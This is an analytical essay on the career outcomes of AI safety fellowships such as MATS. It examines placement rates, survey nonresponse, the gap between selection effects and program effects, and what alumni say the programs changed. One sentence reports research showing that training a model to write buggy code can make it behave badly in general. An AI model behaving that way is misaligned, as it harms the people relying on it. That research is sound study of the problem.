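Other fellows go into universities. MATS lists several academic groups that its alumni have joined, including David Bau's lab at Northeastern and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Joining such a group does not always mean starting a PhD. Sam Marks, for example, worked with Bau as a postdoc.

The figures for doctoral study are small and combine people in different situations. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS staff followed up 18 of its fellows and found that four (22%) were pursuing a PhD. In one passage, the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes the four as having transitioned to academia. In another, it counts two people who had carried out their first-choice plan by "entering or continuing" a PhD. Rocket and colleagues had found that 48% of the cohort these fellows came from were studying for a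 bachelor's degree, a master's degree or a PhD, so some of the four may have returned to a PhD they had already started.

When a fellow returns to a PhD, the program cannot have caused the PhD place, but it may have changed what they do in it. One respondent to the 2024 survey had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Wes Gurnee also returned to his PhD. A change of topic could be a large effect if the student would otherwise have written a thesis unrelated to safety. For a student already planning to work on interpretability, the program may have provided only a better idea or a new collaborator.

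A fellowship can help someone get into a PhD program if it comes before they apply, because admissions committees value a paper and a reference from a well-known mentor. American universities mostly take applications in December for the following autumn, so a fellow who spends January to March at MATS and starts a PhD that September has usually applied before the program began. Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in summer 2022 and then started his PhD at Berkeley. The fellowship might have helped him get in if he started in autumn 2023, but if he started in autumn 2022, Berkeley had almost certainly admitted him before he arrived at MATS.

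University admissions committees and MATS mentors look for many of the same things, so fellows who start PhDs might have done so without MATS. Some applicants MATS rejects presumably start PhDs in the same subjects. Without knowing how many do, one cannot tell whether the program helped fellows get their places.

A few fellows move in the opposite direction, from PhD programs into jobs. One respondent in 2024 was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic and planned to pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future". Treutlein may have done something similar, since he was working at Anthropic by 2024, at most about two years after starting at Berkeley. Hobbhahn was still writing his thesis when he became Apollo's chief executive. In cases like these, the alternative to the new job was several more years of university research, perhaps on a related subject. The gain from taking the job could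 be large if it gives access to better models and colleagues, but it is smaller than for someone who would otherwise have left research.

The program can also affect people at a fellow's university who never took part. One survey respondent reported getting more people there interested in alignment research and said their advisor would teach a course on safety the next semester. The respondent thought this happened more than six months sooner because of MATS, and possibly would not have happened without it. A table of job outcomes might list this person only as a student.

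## How the placement percentages are computed

The published placement rates for these fellowships run from 61% to 90%, but the programs count different kinds of work, leave out different people and report outcomes as of different dates. A program might count the same student as a success or a failure, depending on how it words its categories and whether the student answers its survey.

### What the 78% is made of

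The placement figure from MATS's 2024 alumni survey is the easiest to break down because MATS published its components. The survey covered the first four programs, the last of which ran in the summer of 2023. Of the 72 respondents, 49% (35 people) described their current work as "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% (21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups to get 56 out of 72, or 78%.

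The 49% includes internships as well as jobs, and it may include some people who were still in training. One of the alumni MATS describes was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, the part-time program that Hobbhahn had attended. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research from MATS. MATS does not say which boxes these two ticked, but both could reasonably have ticked one that counts toward the 49%.

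Another part of the survey suggests that fewer people had been hired. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If the others in that group accepted offers at the same rate, about 25 of the 72 had found a job this way, ten fewer than said they were working or interning. The rest may have been interns, students, founders or people who got work without a formal application.

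Independent research is even harder to classify, because it can mean having a grant and a good project or being between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Someone in that position could count as a success in June and leave the field by December. The 78% is a fair measure of how many respondents were doing safety research in 2024, but even 49% is probably too high for the share who had found a lasting place in the field.

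### The people who did not answer

The response rate was 46%, so about 85 of the roughly 157 eligible alumni did not answer. Based on the survey alone, the true share working on AI safety could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 were, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

Both extremes are very unlikely. If a share *x* of non-respondents worked on safety, the true rate was about 36% + 0.54*x*. The headline figure of 78% is right only if *x* is also 78%. If *x* was 50%, the true rate was 63%, and if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on safety, it was 57%.

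There is reason to think *x* was lower than 78%. People who have left a field have little reason to answer a survey about their career in it, and some may be embarrassed to. Busy people with good jobs also ignore surveys, which would make *x* higher. But the 2024 survey probably had the same bias toward successful alumni as the 2025 survey, whose results MATS (2026) treats only as an upper bound.

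The same calculation applies to the extension that followed the Winter 2023–24 program. MATS reports that 61% of extension fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the end. This is 11 of the 18 who replied, out of 36 fellows. Another four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed.

| Reported rate | Known outcomes | If no one else succeeded | If everyone else did |
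|---|---|---|---|
| 78%: jobs, internships and independent research, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | 36% | 90% |
| 49%: jobs and internships only, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | 22% | 76% |
| 61%: full-time safety work after the Spring 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | 31% | 81% |

"Full-time" is also a loose criterion. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, and some of them must be among the 11 counted as full-time, because jobs at established organizations, PhDs and the one new organization account for only about eight people. MATS says in its summary that 6%, or one person, were at technical safety organizations, and later that about 17%, or three people, had found work at established organizations, perhaps including some that do other kinds of work. The placement rate for the same 18 people could therefore be given as 61%, 17% or 6%, depending on what counts as a placement.

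### Why the MATS rate went from 80% to 75%

In its call for applications in autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, MATS dropped the cut-off and said that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security", and gave a total of 446 fellows. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd went further, telling The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of the 446 had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants.

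Taken literally, Kidd's version is very hard to believe. Of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort, 75 were staying on for a six-month extension and were still in the program when he spoke, so at most 371 of the 446 people had finished. Eighty percent of 446 is 357, so at least 96% of those who had finished would have needed permanent jobs in the field. Kidd was probably applying the rate for pre-2025 alumni to everyone.

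MATS now says that 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". This restores a cut-off, set one year later than the earlier one. The category may be the old one under a new name, because MATS now says its initials stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

Moving the cut-off added everyone who finished in 2025, and the overall share of alumni in the field fell to 75%. There were about 310 alumni before that year, so if the 446 are all the alumni from before 2026, the change added about 136 people. If 80% of the older alumni were still in the field, then 64% of the newer ones were. If 80% of the newer alumni were in the field instead, then the rate among the older ones fell to about 73%, meaning about 22 more of them had left than had joined or returned.

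Most of the drop is more likely due to delay. Some recent alumni have degrees to finish, and others are still looking for work, as several of the Spring 2024 extension fellows were after five months. But people do leave, and MATS may have checked its records more carefully the second time. MATS could show which explanation is right by publishing a current rate for the same pre-2025 alumni.

### Surveys and looking people up

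MATS has not said how it got the 80% or the 75%, but it probably looked up where its alumni had gone. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked how many alumni worked at AI labs, MATS replied that it was researching where every alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. It promised to share the results separately.

The 2025 alumni survey is a less likely source. Of the 123 responses MATS received, at most about 60 came from people whose latest cohort was before 2025, or roughly a fifth of the alumni from those years. If the 80% were based only on those responses, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 96%. The survey results also don't match the claim well, because between 83% and 100% of respondents from each of the later cohorts were at AI safety organizations.

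If MATS did look everyone up, its later rates are much better evidence than the 78%, because they don't depend on alumni volunteering the information. But some alumni will have no public profile or an outdated one, and whoever does the counting has to decide whether to leave them out or treat them as failures.

Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* shows how to report this. The American college had reliable information on 192 of 294 graduates, 66 from survey answers and 126 from LinkedIn and other sources. It publishes this "knowledge rate" of 65% along with the share who were working or studying, 98%. If the 98% refers to the 192, the true share of all 294 graduates lies between 64% and 99%. The fellowships could publish the same information in one sentence.

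LASR Labs reports the highest rate and gives the fewest details about it. In its call for the cohort starting in January 2027, it says 90% of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". On a natural reading, this includes someone who worked in the field for six months and then left, whereas MATS says its 75% are working in the field now. The work need not be research either, since LASR's list of employers includes Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

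LASR Labs has also kept the 90% figure while adding cohorts. It used the figure when recruiting for summer 2026 and in an earlier call that still listed the funder under its old name. Each new cohort may have done about as well as the ones before, or nobody may have recalculated the figure. LASR does not give the number of alumni, the date or the method, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right or work out bounds like those for MATS.

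### Clay's nine fellowships

Christopher Clay's dataset, the broadest outside one, covers 647 people from nine fellowships: MATS (218 people), PIBBSS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart and IAPS. The nine lists add up to 665, presumably because some people did more than one fellowship. Clay found that about 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

Clay produced this figure quickly. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Another person classifying the same profiles might well disagree about a policy analyst who sometimes writes on AI, or a PhD student whose thesis is only partly about safety. Clay says the result shows a direction but is not conclusive.

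His 80% matches MATS's rate for its older alumni, but this is weak confirmation because a third of his people came from MATS and he found everyone through LinkedIn. His dataset therefore includes only alumni who mention their fellowship there, which he estimates is between a third and a half of the total. Someone who now works at a bank has less reason to list an AI safety fellowship than someone who hopes for another job in the field. One reader pointed out to him that senior safety researchers may also leave it off to avoid unwanted messages, though the reader thought this was less common.

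Clay looked people up, but the alumni he missed create the same problem as unanswered surveys. If his profiles cover half of all alumni, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they cover a third, from 27% to 93%. MATS could avoid most of this problem because it has a list of everyone it admitted, so it doesn't need them to mention the program online.

### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

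Some alumni take jobs that could work against the aims of the fellowship. Many people in the field think "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful, adds to the danger. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his dataset, about 30, worked at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team. In the 2024 survey, MATS reported that one respondent (1.4%) was working or interning on capabilities.

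MATS first gave this figure as 7%, or five people, and later corrected it. Two of the five had finished the program too late for the survey to cover them. Two others first answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Counting these late responses would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS says this would be misleading because several other alumni also answered late.

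The correction seems reasonable, but the resulting number is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for one case in 72 runs from almost zero to about 7.5%, and that doesn't account for the people who never replied. Two of the three capabilities workers also replied late, which is a little worrying because late respondents had ignored the survey for months and may resemble those who never replied. Testing this would require knowing how many others replied late and what they were doing.

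MATS has since reported, from career data it collected over time, that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, compared with 56 to one in the 2024 survey, or 35 to one without the independent researchers. If 80% of alumni have safety jobs, then 10% have capabilities jobs, or about 31 of the 310 or so alumni from before 2025. Later cohorts may have gone into capabilities more often, or MATS may have changed how it classified jobs. But if the new figure comes from looking people up, the survey probably missed many of the alumni who had gone into capabilities.

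Clay's 4.5% and the 10% measure different things. Clay's figure leaves out capabilities work at start-ups and at technology companies that are not frontier labs. It also includes people at frontier labs who might be doing neither kind of work, such as lawyers. Several of his fellowships train people for policy or journalism, and they are less likely to end up building models.

The line between the two kinds of work is also unclear. In the 2024 survey, people on safety teams at the big labs generally ticked alignment and control, but some also ticked capabilities. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, but it also made the models useful enough to sell, which encouraged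 companies to build stronger ones.

Other people care more about the employer than about the work. One reader asked Clay what share of fellows worked at frontier labs in any role, and described those labs as the ones creating the risks. Some critics go further and say a company's safety team mainly improves its reputation. On that view, a safety research job at such a company is a bad outcome even if the fellow never works on capabilities. Someone who thinks frontier labs will build powerful AI anyway, and that their safety teams make it less dangerous, would call the same job one of the best outcomes a fellowship could have.

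Arthur Conmy's post-training work at Google DeepMind is a good test case because post-training can make a model both better behaved and more useful. He could truthfully have ticked both boxes in the survey. Clay would have had to decide whether Conmy's team was a safety team. The reader who objected to frontier labs would have counted him as working at one, whatever his team was called.

People who agree on the count can still disagree about what it means. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because the same number of people adds proportionally more to the smaller group. How much this helps depends on whether safety work is purely protective. If much of it also speeds up the development of powerful models, as Kidd's example suggests, the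 benefit is smaller and could disappear.

### Why there is no rate for interpretability fellows

None of these sources reports outcomes by research subject. MATS noted in 2024 that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among respondents who planned to continue research, but did not say how many there were or what jobs they had.

A program's overall placement rate is a poor guide to the rate for a group within it. Suppose a program places 80% of a cohort, and 44% of the cohort work on interpretability, as Kidd estimated for the winter of 2023–24. The rate for interpretability fellows could be anywhere from about 55%, if everyone else found a place, to 100%, if everyone who didn't find a place worked on other subjects. If interpretability fellows were only a quarter of the cohort, their rate could be as low as 20%.

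Many jobs outside interpretability also count as successes. A fellow who spent three months on sparse autoencoders and now works on AI policy presumably counts toward MATS's 75%.

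## How strongly the programs select, and what that does to their success rates

A placement rate covers only the people a program admitted. Even if the program traced all its alumni and counted their jobs sensibly, the rate would not show how many would have had those jobs anyway. Economists have a standard way to split the difference in outcomes between fellows and rejected applicants into the part the program caused and the part due to differences that existed before it.

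### The program effect and the selection effect

Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the program and Y₀ the same person's outcome without it. Here the outcome is 1 if the person has a job in AI safety at a fixed date and 0 if not. D=1 means that the program admitted the person, and D=0 that it turned them away. E[ ] stands for an average, so E[Y₁ | D=1] is the share of fellows who have such a job, which is the placement rate. E[Y₀ | D=0] is the same share among rejected applicants. The gap between the two groups is

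E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0].

Now add and subtract E[Y₀ | D=1], the share of fellows who would have had such a job without the program:

(E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=1]) + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0]).

The first bracket, which equals E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1], is the program effect. It compares fellows' average outcome with what it would have been without the program. The second is the selection effect, which is how much the average outcomes of fellows and rejected applicants would have differed if neither group had done the program.

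Nobody can observe E[Y₀ | D=1], the share of fellows who would have had jobs in the field without the program, because every fellow did the program. The table uses three invented values for it, along with the 75% placement rate that MATS reports and an assumption that 20% of rejected applicants have jobs in the field.

| Fellows who would have had such a job anyway | Program effect | Selection effect | Stipend and compute per extra person in the field |
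|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55 points | 0 points | $79,000 |
| 45% | 30 points | 25 points | $144,000 |
| 70% | 5 points | 50 points | $864,000 |

In every row, the program would publish the same 75% success rate, and the gap between its fellows and its rejected applicants would be the same 55 points. But the program in the top row brings 55 extra people into the field for every 100 fellows, while the one in the bottom row brings five. The cost column is based on the $43,200 in stipend and compute that MATS offers each fellow for January 2027. It leaves out housing, staff and mentors' time, so the true costs would be higher.

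The unknown share of fellows who would have entered the field without the program also depends on when it is measured, because many would have found another way in over time. A program that only speeds up careers will therefore always look more effective soon after it ends than it does later. Perhaps 45% of fellows would have been in the field after one year without the program, and 70% after three years. If the placement rate stays at 75%, the program's effect shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5.

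Selective schools raise the same problem. In *Sorting or Supporting?*, Chin and Kocks (2025) studied New York City's kindergarten programs for gifted children, using both an exam cutoff and the lotteries that help assign places. The programs changed the children's classrooms substantially but had no detectable impact on achievement, with estimated effects below 0.04 standard deviations. The results for access to elite secondary schools were more favorable. A research fellowship for adults is very different from kindergarten, so this is not a forecast for MATS, but it is a reason not to treat an impressive intake as evidence of good teaching.

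### Nanda's funnel

Neel Nanda learns a lot about applicants before he admits them to his stream. The research task in his August 2025 application took 12 to 20 hours, plus up to two more for a summary. Ideally, he learns something new from an application, which usually means it has a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear write-up. He encouraged applicants to use language models because researchers use them.

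The paid online phase, for about 32 people, was to last five weeks. The first three would be part-time, for reading, small projects and meeting possible partners, and the last two would be full-time, for a research sprint in pairs. Nanda would choose his eight or so fellows based mainly on their work in the sprint. By that point, he has usually seen each fellow attempt two pieces of research.

Each step in Nanda's selection process probably raises the share of fellows who would have done well without him. People who spend 12 hours on an unpaid application are unusually keen, and people who do good work in a two-week sprint can evidently do some research already. Nanda says the typical fellow in his stream publishes a paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first author. That is impressive for such a short program, but he chose these people because they could produce good research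 quickly, and some of them would surely have published anyway.

The applicants Nanda turns away also benefit from the process. In the summer 2025 round, five people who did only the online phase found other MATS mentors as a result, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. He has also heard from unsuccessful applicants who enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. Comparing his in-person fellows with everyone else who applied would therefore miss some of the stream's benefit, because both groups received it.

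Nanda's fellows arrive with very different amounts of experience. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels each had several strong interpretability papers before they joined. Nanda reports that both say he still added a fair amount of value, and he may well have improved their work, but each already had a good chance of getting an interpretability job. In the summer of 2025, five of his eight fellows had minimal experience of the subject. By halfway through the program, some of them had helped explain why training a model to write buggy code can make it behave badly in general.

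An average over such a cohort can hide large differences in how much the program helped each fellow. Suppose the three more experienced fellows each had a 70% chance of a job in the field without the program, the five newcomers each had a 30% chance, and the program raised everyone's chance to 75%. The average effect would be 30 percentage points, as in the middle row of the table, but only 5 points for the experienced fellows and 45 for the newcomers.

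Newcomers to interpretability can still have excellent prospects elsewhere. Nanda's four most recent cohorts, as of August 2025, included five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. They would probably have had successful careers without him, though in another field. So a stream can select very strongly for ability and still have a large effect on what its participants work on. Selection would have a large effect on success rates if success were measured by salary, and a much smaller one if it were measured by getting a job in interpretability.

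### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

The most detailed account of the main MATS selection process is an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026. It is not on MATS's website, and there is no sign that MATS has announced it. Whoever made it seems to have had internal records, because it links applications from several cohorts to mentors' later ratings. An AI system probably did much of the work. The technical notes mention "project memory" and CLAUDE.md, a file where users of Anthropic's coding assistant leave it instructions.

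The analysis's totals are plausible. MATS says it accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants for summer 2025, when the cohort had 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants. The analysis gives 2,203 for the following summer. But nobody has publicly vouched for the analysis, so it is better used as an illustration than as the sole basis for a conclusion. The same caution applies to the results of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, because they come from the same source.

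One part of the analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives these numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular streams | 804 | 36% |
| Got as far as a work test, interview or similar review | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
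| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The other 63 people whom a stream ranked went on a waiting list. The largest cut came before any mentor read an application. For the empirical track, which includes interpretability, a language model graded applicants, and MATS combined the grades into a score that was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. MATS reduced the research part by 15% if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 40% if it was in a distant one.

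If this description is right, the score favored people who were already close to the field. In the analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was also the type most strongly associated with selection. Both criteria are sensible ways to find people who can start quickly. Such people are also more likely to end up in AI safety without MATS, so they probably increase the selection effect on the outcome that MATS reports.

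The size of a program's selection effect depends on how closely its choices follow applicants' prospects without the program. A low acceptance rate does not create the effect by itself. If MATS had chosen 126 applicants at random, it would still have accepted 5.7% of them, but its fellows would have had the same prospects, on average, as the applicants it rejected.

Suppose that 20% of all applicants would have ended up in the field without MATS, that MATS accepts the 5.7% it rates highest overall, and that both its ratings and applicants' underlying prospects follow bell curves. If the correlation between ratings and prospects is only 0.3, about 40% of the fellows would have ended up in the field anyway. If it is 0.5, about 57% would have. With a placement rate of 75%, the program's effect would be 35 points in the first case and 18 in the second. MATS could misjudge many applicants and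 still select a cohort with far better prospects than the average applicant, because it accepts so few.

The selection effect also depends on what MATS selects for. The acceptance rate was 33% in summer 2022, and MATS says its bar has risen with every program since. One critic replied publicly that the typical participant had become worse, and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS disputed this but agreed that more of its mentors now care mainly about research ability. If that is the main change, the selection effect may have grown faster for technical jobs in general than for safety jobs. A skilled engineer with little interest in AI risk would have done well without MATS, but perhaps not in AI safety.

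The two sides also lack a good measure to settle the argument. MATS cited rising mentor ratings, but in the unsigned analysis, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four recent cohorts. Mentors may judge each fellow against what they have come to expect, and if so, flat ratings would fit either view.

### How well can anyone predict a good researcher?

In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan (2023) published an anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people. The researcher had met them all before 2021, and each already cared about AI safety when they met. The researcher gave each person two scores out of ten, one for how promising they had seemed at that meeting and one for how promising they seemed at the time of scoring.

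The scores rose by only 0.05 on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most scores lie between 5 and 8. Overestimates and underestimates canceled out, so the small average change doesn't show that the original scores were accurate. The two people who now seemed most promising had originally struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher also had to reconstruct the original scores from memory. If knowing how people turned out influenced those scores, the original errors were probably larger.

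These judgments came from meetings, so they are weaker evidence about a process like Nanda's. But longer observation does not remove the problem. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She said employers mostly want to know how fast somebody will improve, which is harder to see than what they can already do. Most programs have much less to go on than a work trial. Chan notes that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD program are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application.

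Chan also knows a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or REMIX rejected them. If this is common, rejection itself widens the gap between fellows and rejected applicants, regardless of ability, because the rejected applicants do worse than they would have if the program had never existed.

Two careful selectors can also disagree about the same people. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in the main MATS process for summer 2026. Fourteen of them failed the stage that relied on the language model's grades, yet eight of those fourteen were ranked by at least one stream. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed, almost the same proportion. This suggests that Nanda selects for different things than the score measures, though it does not prove that the score missed good people, because he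 may have done some of the ranking himself.

The analysis also tests how well application data predicts mentors' ratings of fellows during the program. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts, with 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.077, 0.339 and 0.264). The summary of the whole analysis gives the share as "at most ~25%", but the second cohort's 34% contradicts that.

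Chance may explain these figures, because a regression with many predictors and few people always fits partly by luck. The models seem to have used five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others. The usual correction would lower the figures to about 0%, 23% and 12%, but the analysis doesn't mention making it. Its general claim that applications are poor predictors of ratings is consistent with Chan's evidence, but the exact percentage is not reliable.

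Past publications seem to predict later ones somewhat better. For four cohorts, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* compares pairs of fellows in which one published after the program and the other did not. Models based on application data gave the higher score to the one who published in 72% to 78% of pairs. Those figures are probably too high, because each model was tested on the same people used to build it. In the two latest cohorts, the most useful predictor was a reviewer's rating of the applicant's earlier publications. People who had published before would be expected to publish again, which is a reason to be careful about crediting a fellowship with all its fellows' papers.

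### Why weak prediction among fellows does not mean weak selection

The ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted, so they leave out the applicants with the weakest records, who would have changed the correlation most. Because of this problem, which statisticians call range restriction, the fact that applications barely predict who does well in the program doesn't show that MATS selects ineffectively or that the selection effect is small.

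In the bell-curve model, if MATS's judgment has a correlation of 0.5 with prospects among all applicants, the correlation among the 5.7% it rates highest is only about 0.2. The share of variation that the judgment explains falls from 25% to less than 5%. Anyone who studied only the fellows would think MATS had been close to guessing, even though the correlation among all applicants was still 0.5.

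Something like this may explain an odd result from MATS's coding test. In the unsigned MATS analysis, the test predicted who would pass the admission bar in three cohorts. When an applicant who passed was paired with one who did not, the one who passed had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, though, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* interprets this to mean that the test measures something evaluators value in applicants but that doesn't lead to better work in the program.

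Selection could also make the coding test look useless among fellows, even if coding ability matters a great deal. Mentors weigh several qualities together, so someone who gets in with a poor coding score probably has another strength, such as excellent research ideas, that would raise their ratings. The poor coders in the program are therefore better researchers than poor coders in general.

MATS has long cared about coding ability. After the winter of 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues planned to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering skill. The unsigned analysis now recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. There may be good reasons to do so, since a long test takes up applicants' time, but the lack of a correlation among fellows is not enough to justify it.

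The score that MATS used in summer 2026 shows a similar drop. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, an applicant ranked by a stream outscored an unranked one in 82% of pairs. Among the 791 who applied to particular streams, the figure was 68%. Part of this drop is artificial, because most applicants with low scores never reached the streams and so no mentor could rank them, which inflates the 82%.

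The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors score fellows separately on four qualities, such as research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. If much of that impression reflects how well mentor and fellow got on, no application form could predict it. None of these ratings measures how the same people would have done without MATS, which the formula requires.

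### Choosing the strongest on purpose

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues that MATS "may be measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". She points to the 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey who said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. They might have, but their willingness to work unpaid would not have given them a mentor.

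Ryan Kidd replied that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He wrote that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim to be the deciding factor in every hire. Mentors volunteer their time and have the final say over which fellows are selected, and the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. Kidd presumes those applicants would take a better option, such as a job that started immediately, if they had one. MATS pays less and has less prestige than a full-time job at the UK AI Security Institute or Apollo.

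An applicant with an offer from Apollo would probably take it, so the people who come to MATS are less likely to have had one. This is a good reason to think that a smaller share of fellows would have been working in the field immediately without MATS. It is a much weaker argument about where they would have been 18 months later, because several of the same employers might have hired them by then. Some people may also turn down a decent job to spend three months working with a particular mentor.

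When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who could not find anything better, including some with experience in AI safety research. If so, ability was not enough to get into the field at the time, and many fellows might also have failed to get in without MATS. This supports a larger program effect, but the evidence would be more convincing with figures for what the rejected applicants did next.

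Choosing the strongest people may be right even if most of them would have succeeded anyway. A reader who works on selection for the training program ML4Good replied to Thomas-Walters that the best three participants in a group of about fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined. If a top researcher does ten times as much useful work in a year as an ordinary one, bringing that person into the field six months early is worth as much as causing an ordinary researcher to spend five years in it. When someone else suggested that a few people might account for much of a program's impact, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into the field without help, so the program might make more difference to people it only just accepts.

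She and the ML4Good reader could both be right, since she is talking about whether someone enters the field and the reader is talking about how much they do there. But a program that relies on the value of a few exceptional people has to show how many months it saved them or how much it improved their work. Its placement rate would be almost irrelevant, because those people would have counted as successes whether or not the program helped them.

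Selection may also be useful to employers. Another reader suggested to Thomas-Walters that fellowships save employers the trouble of finding and assessing candidates, and she agreed that this was a real service. Even if 70 of every 100 fellows would have found jobs in the field anyway, the fellowship might have helped employers find them sooner and with less effort. She proposed asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. As a program gets better at picking people, this service becomes more valuable, and the program's placement rate becomes weaker evidence about its training.

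## What alumni say the programs changed

MATS has asked its fellows several times to guess how they would have done without the program. It has asked what they published, how they got their jobs, what they would otherwise have done that season, and whether they would have come without pay. The answers are useful, but some support much weaker claims than the headline percentages suggest.

### Publications

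MATS reported that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 49 of the 72 respondents (68%) had published any alignment research, so the 78% can't be a share of all respondents, which would be 56 people. If it is a share of those 49, about 38 people gave one of the two answers, or 53% of all respondents.

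"Possibly" is a much weaker answer than "probably", but MATS pools them, as Laura Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* The text of MATS's report gives only the combined figure of 78%, or 38 of 49 people. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means 75%. If all 38 answered "possibly", MATS caused about 10 people to publish something they otherwise would not have, compared with about 29 if all 38 answered "probably". The 78% is compatible with either number, even if everyone judged their own case well.

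Fewer people said the program had sped up their publication. About seven (14%) said it did so by one to six months, and about five (10%) by more than six months. Respondents could apparently tick several boxes, as some of the founders did, so these figures can't simply be added to the 78%. Even if the seven each gained six months and the five each gained a year, the average gain across all 49 would be about two months. Most of the claimed effect on publications therefore comes from work that might never have existed without the program. About four people (8%) said the program had made their publication much better.

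A program can also easily cause a particular paper. Ines, the invented fellow, wrote about sparse autoencoders because her mentor knew of a good problem. Without the fellowship, she might have spent the same months on a different paper of similar quality. She could truthfully say that her paper would not have existed without MATS, even if MATS had no effect on how much research she published.

The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, and 45% of respondents had written one. Someone researching alone could have posted there without a mentor or a reviewer, but would have found it harder to produce a conference paper with a senior co-author. An answer of "probably" would therefore be more informative if MATS reported it separately for each kind of publication.

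### Skills, credentials and jobs

MATS also asked the roughly 39 alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job whether the program had helped. Of these, 8% (about three people) said it had contributed nothing to their progress, 49% (about 19) said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% (about 15) said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning evidence of ability that an employer can easily check, such as a paper.

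These alumni say that MATS helped, which is a weaker claim than saying they would not have got the job without it. A fellow can learn a lot in the program and still have been good enough for the job beforehand. Candidates also rarely find out why an employer chose them. They may know that they learned to run experiments faster, but not whether the hiring manager cared about that, their paper or their mentor's recommendation.

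A few people went further and credited MATS with a specific hire. One respondent in 2024 said the skills they built and the workshop paper they wrote at MATS "led directly" to a job in AI alignment. In the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, another fellow said their hiring "probably only happened because of MATS". Ryan Kidd has cited Sara Price, who went to Anthropic, as someone whose hiring depended on the program. Anthropic could confirm this better than Kidd, because it knows who else applied and what it valued in her application.

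When asked which parts of the program had made a difference, 32 of the 123 respondents to the late-2025 survey named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from MATS staff. According to the commentary in MATS's unsigned analysis, connections and résumés "dominate the list" and alumni named skills less often, but skill came first in the analysis's own table.

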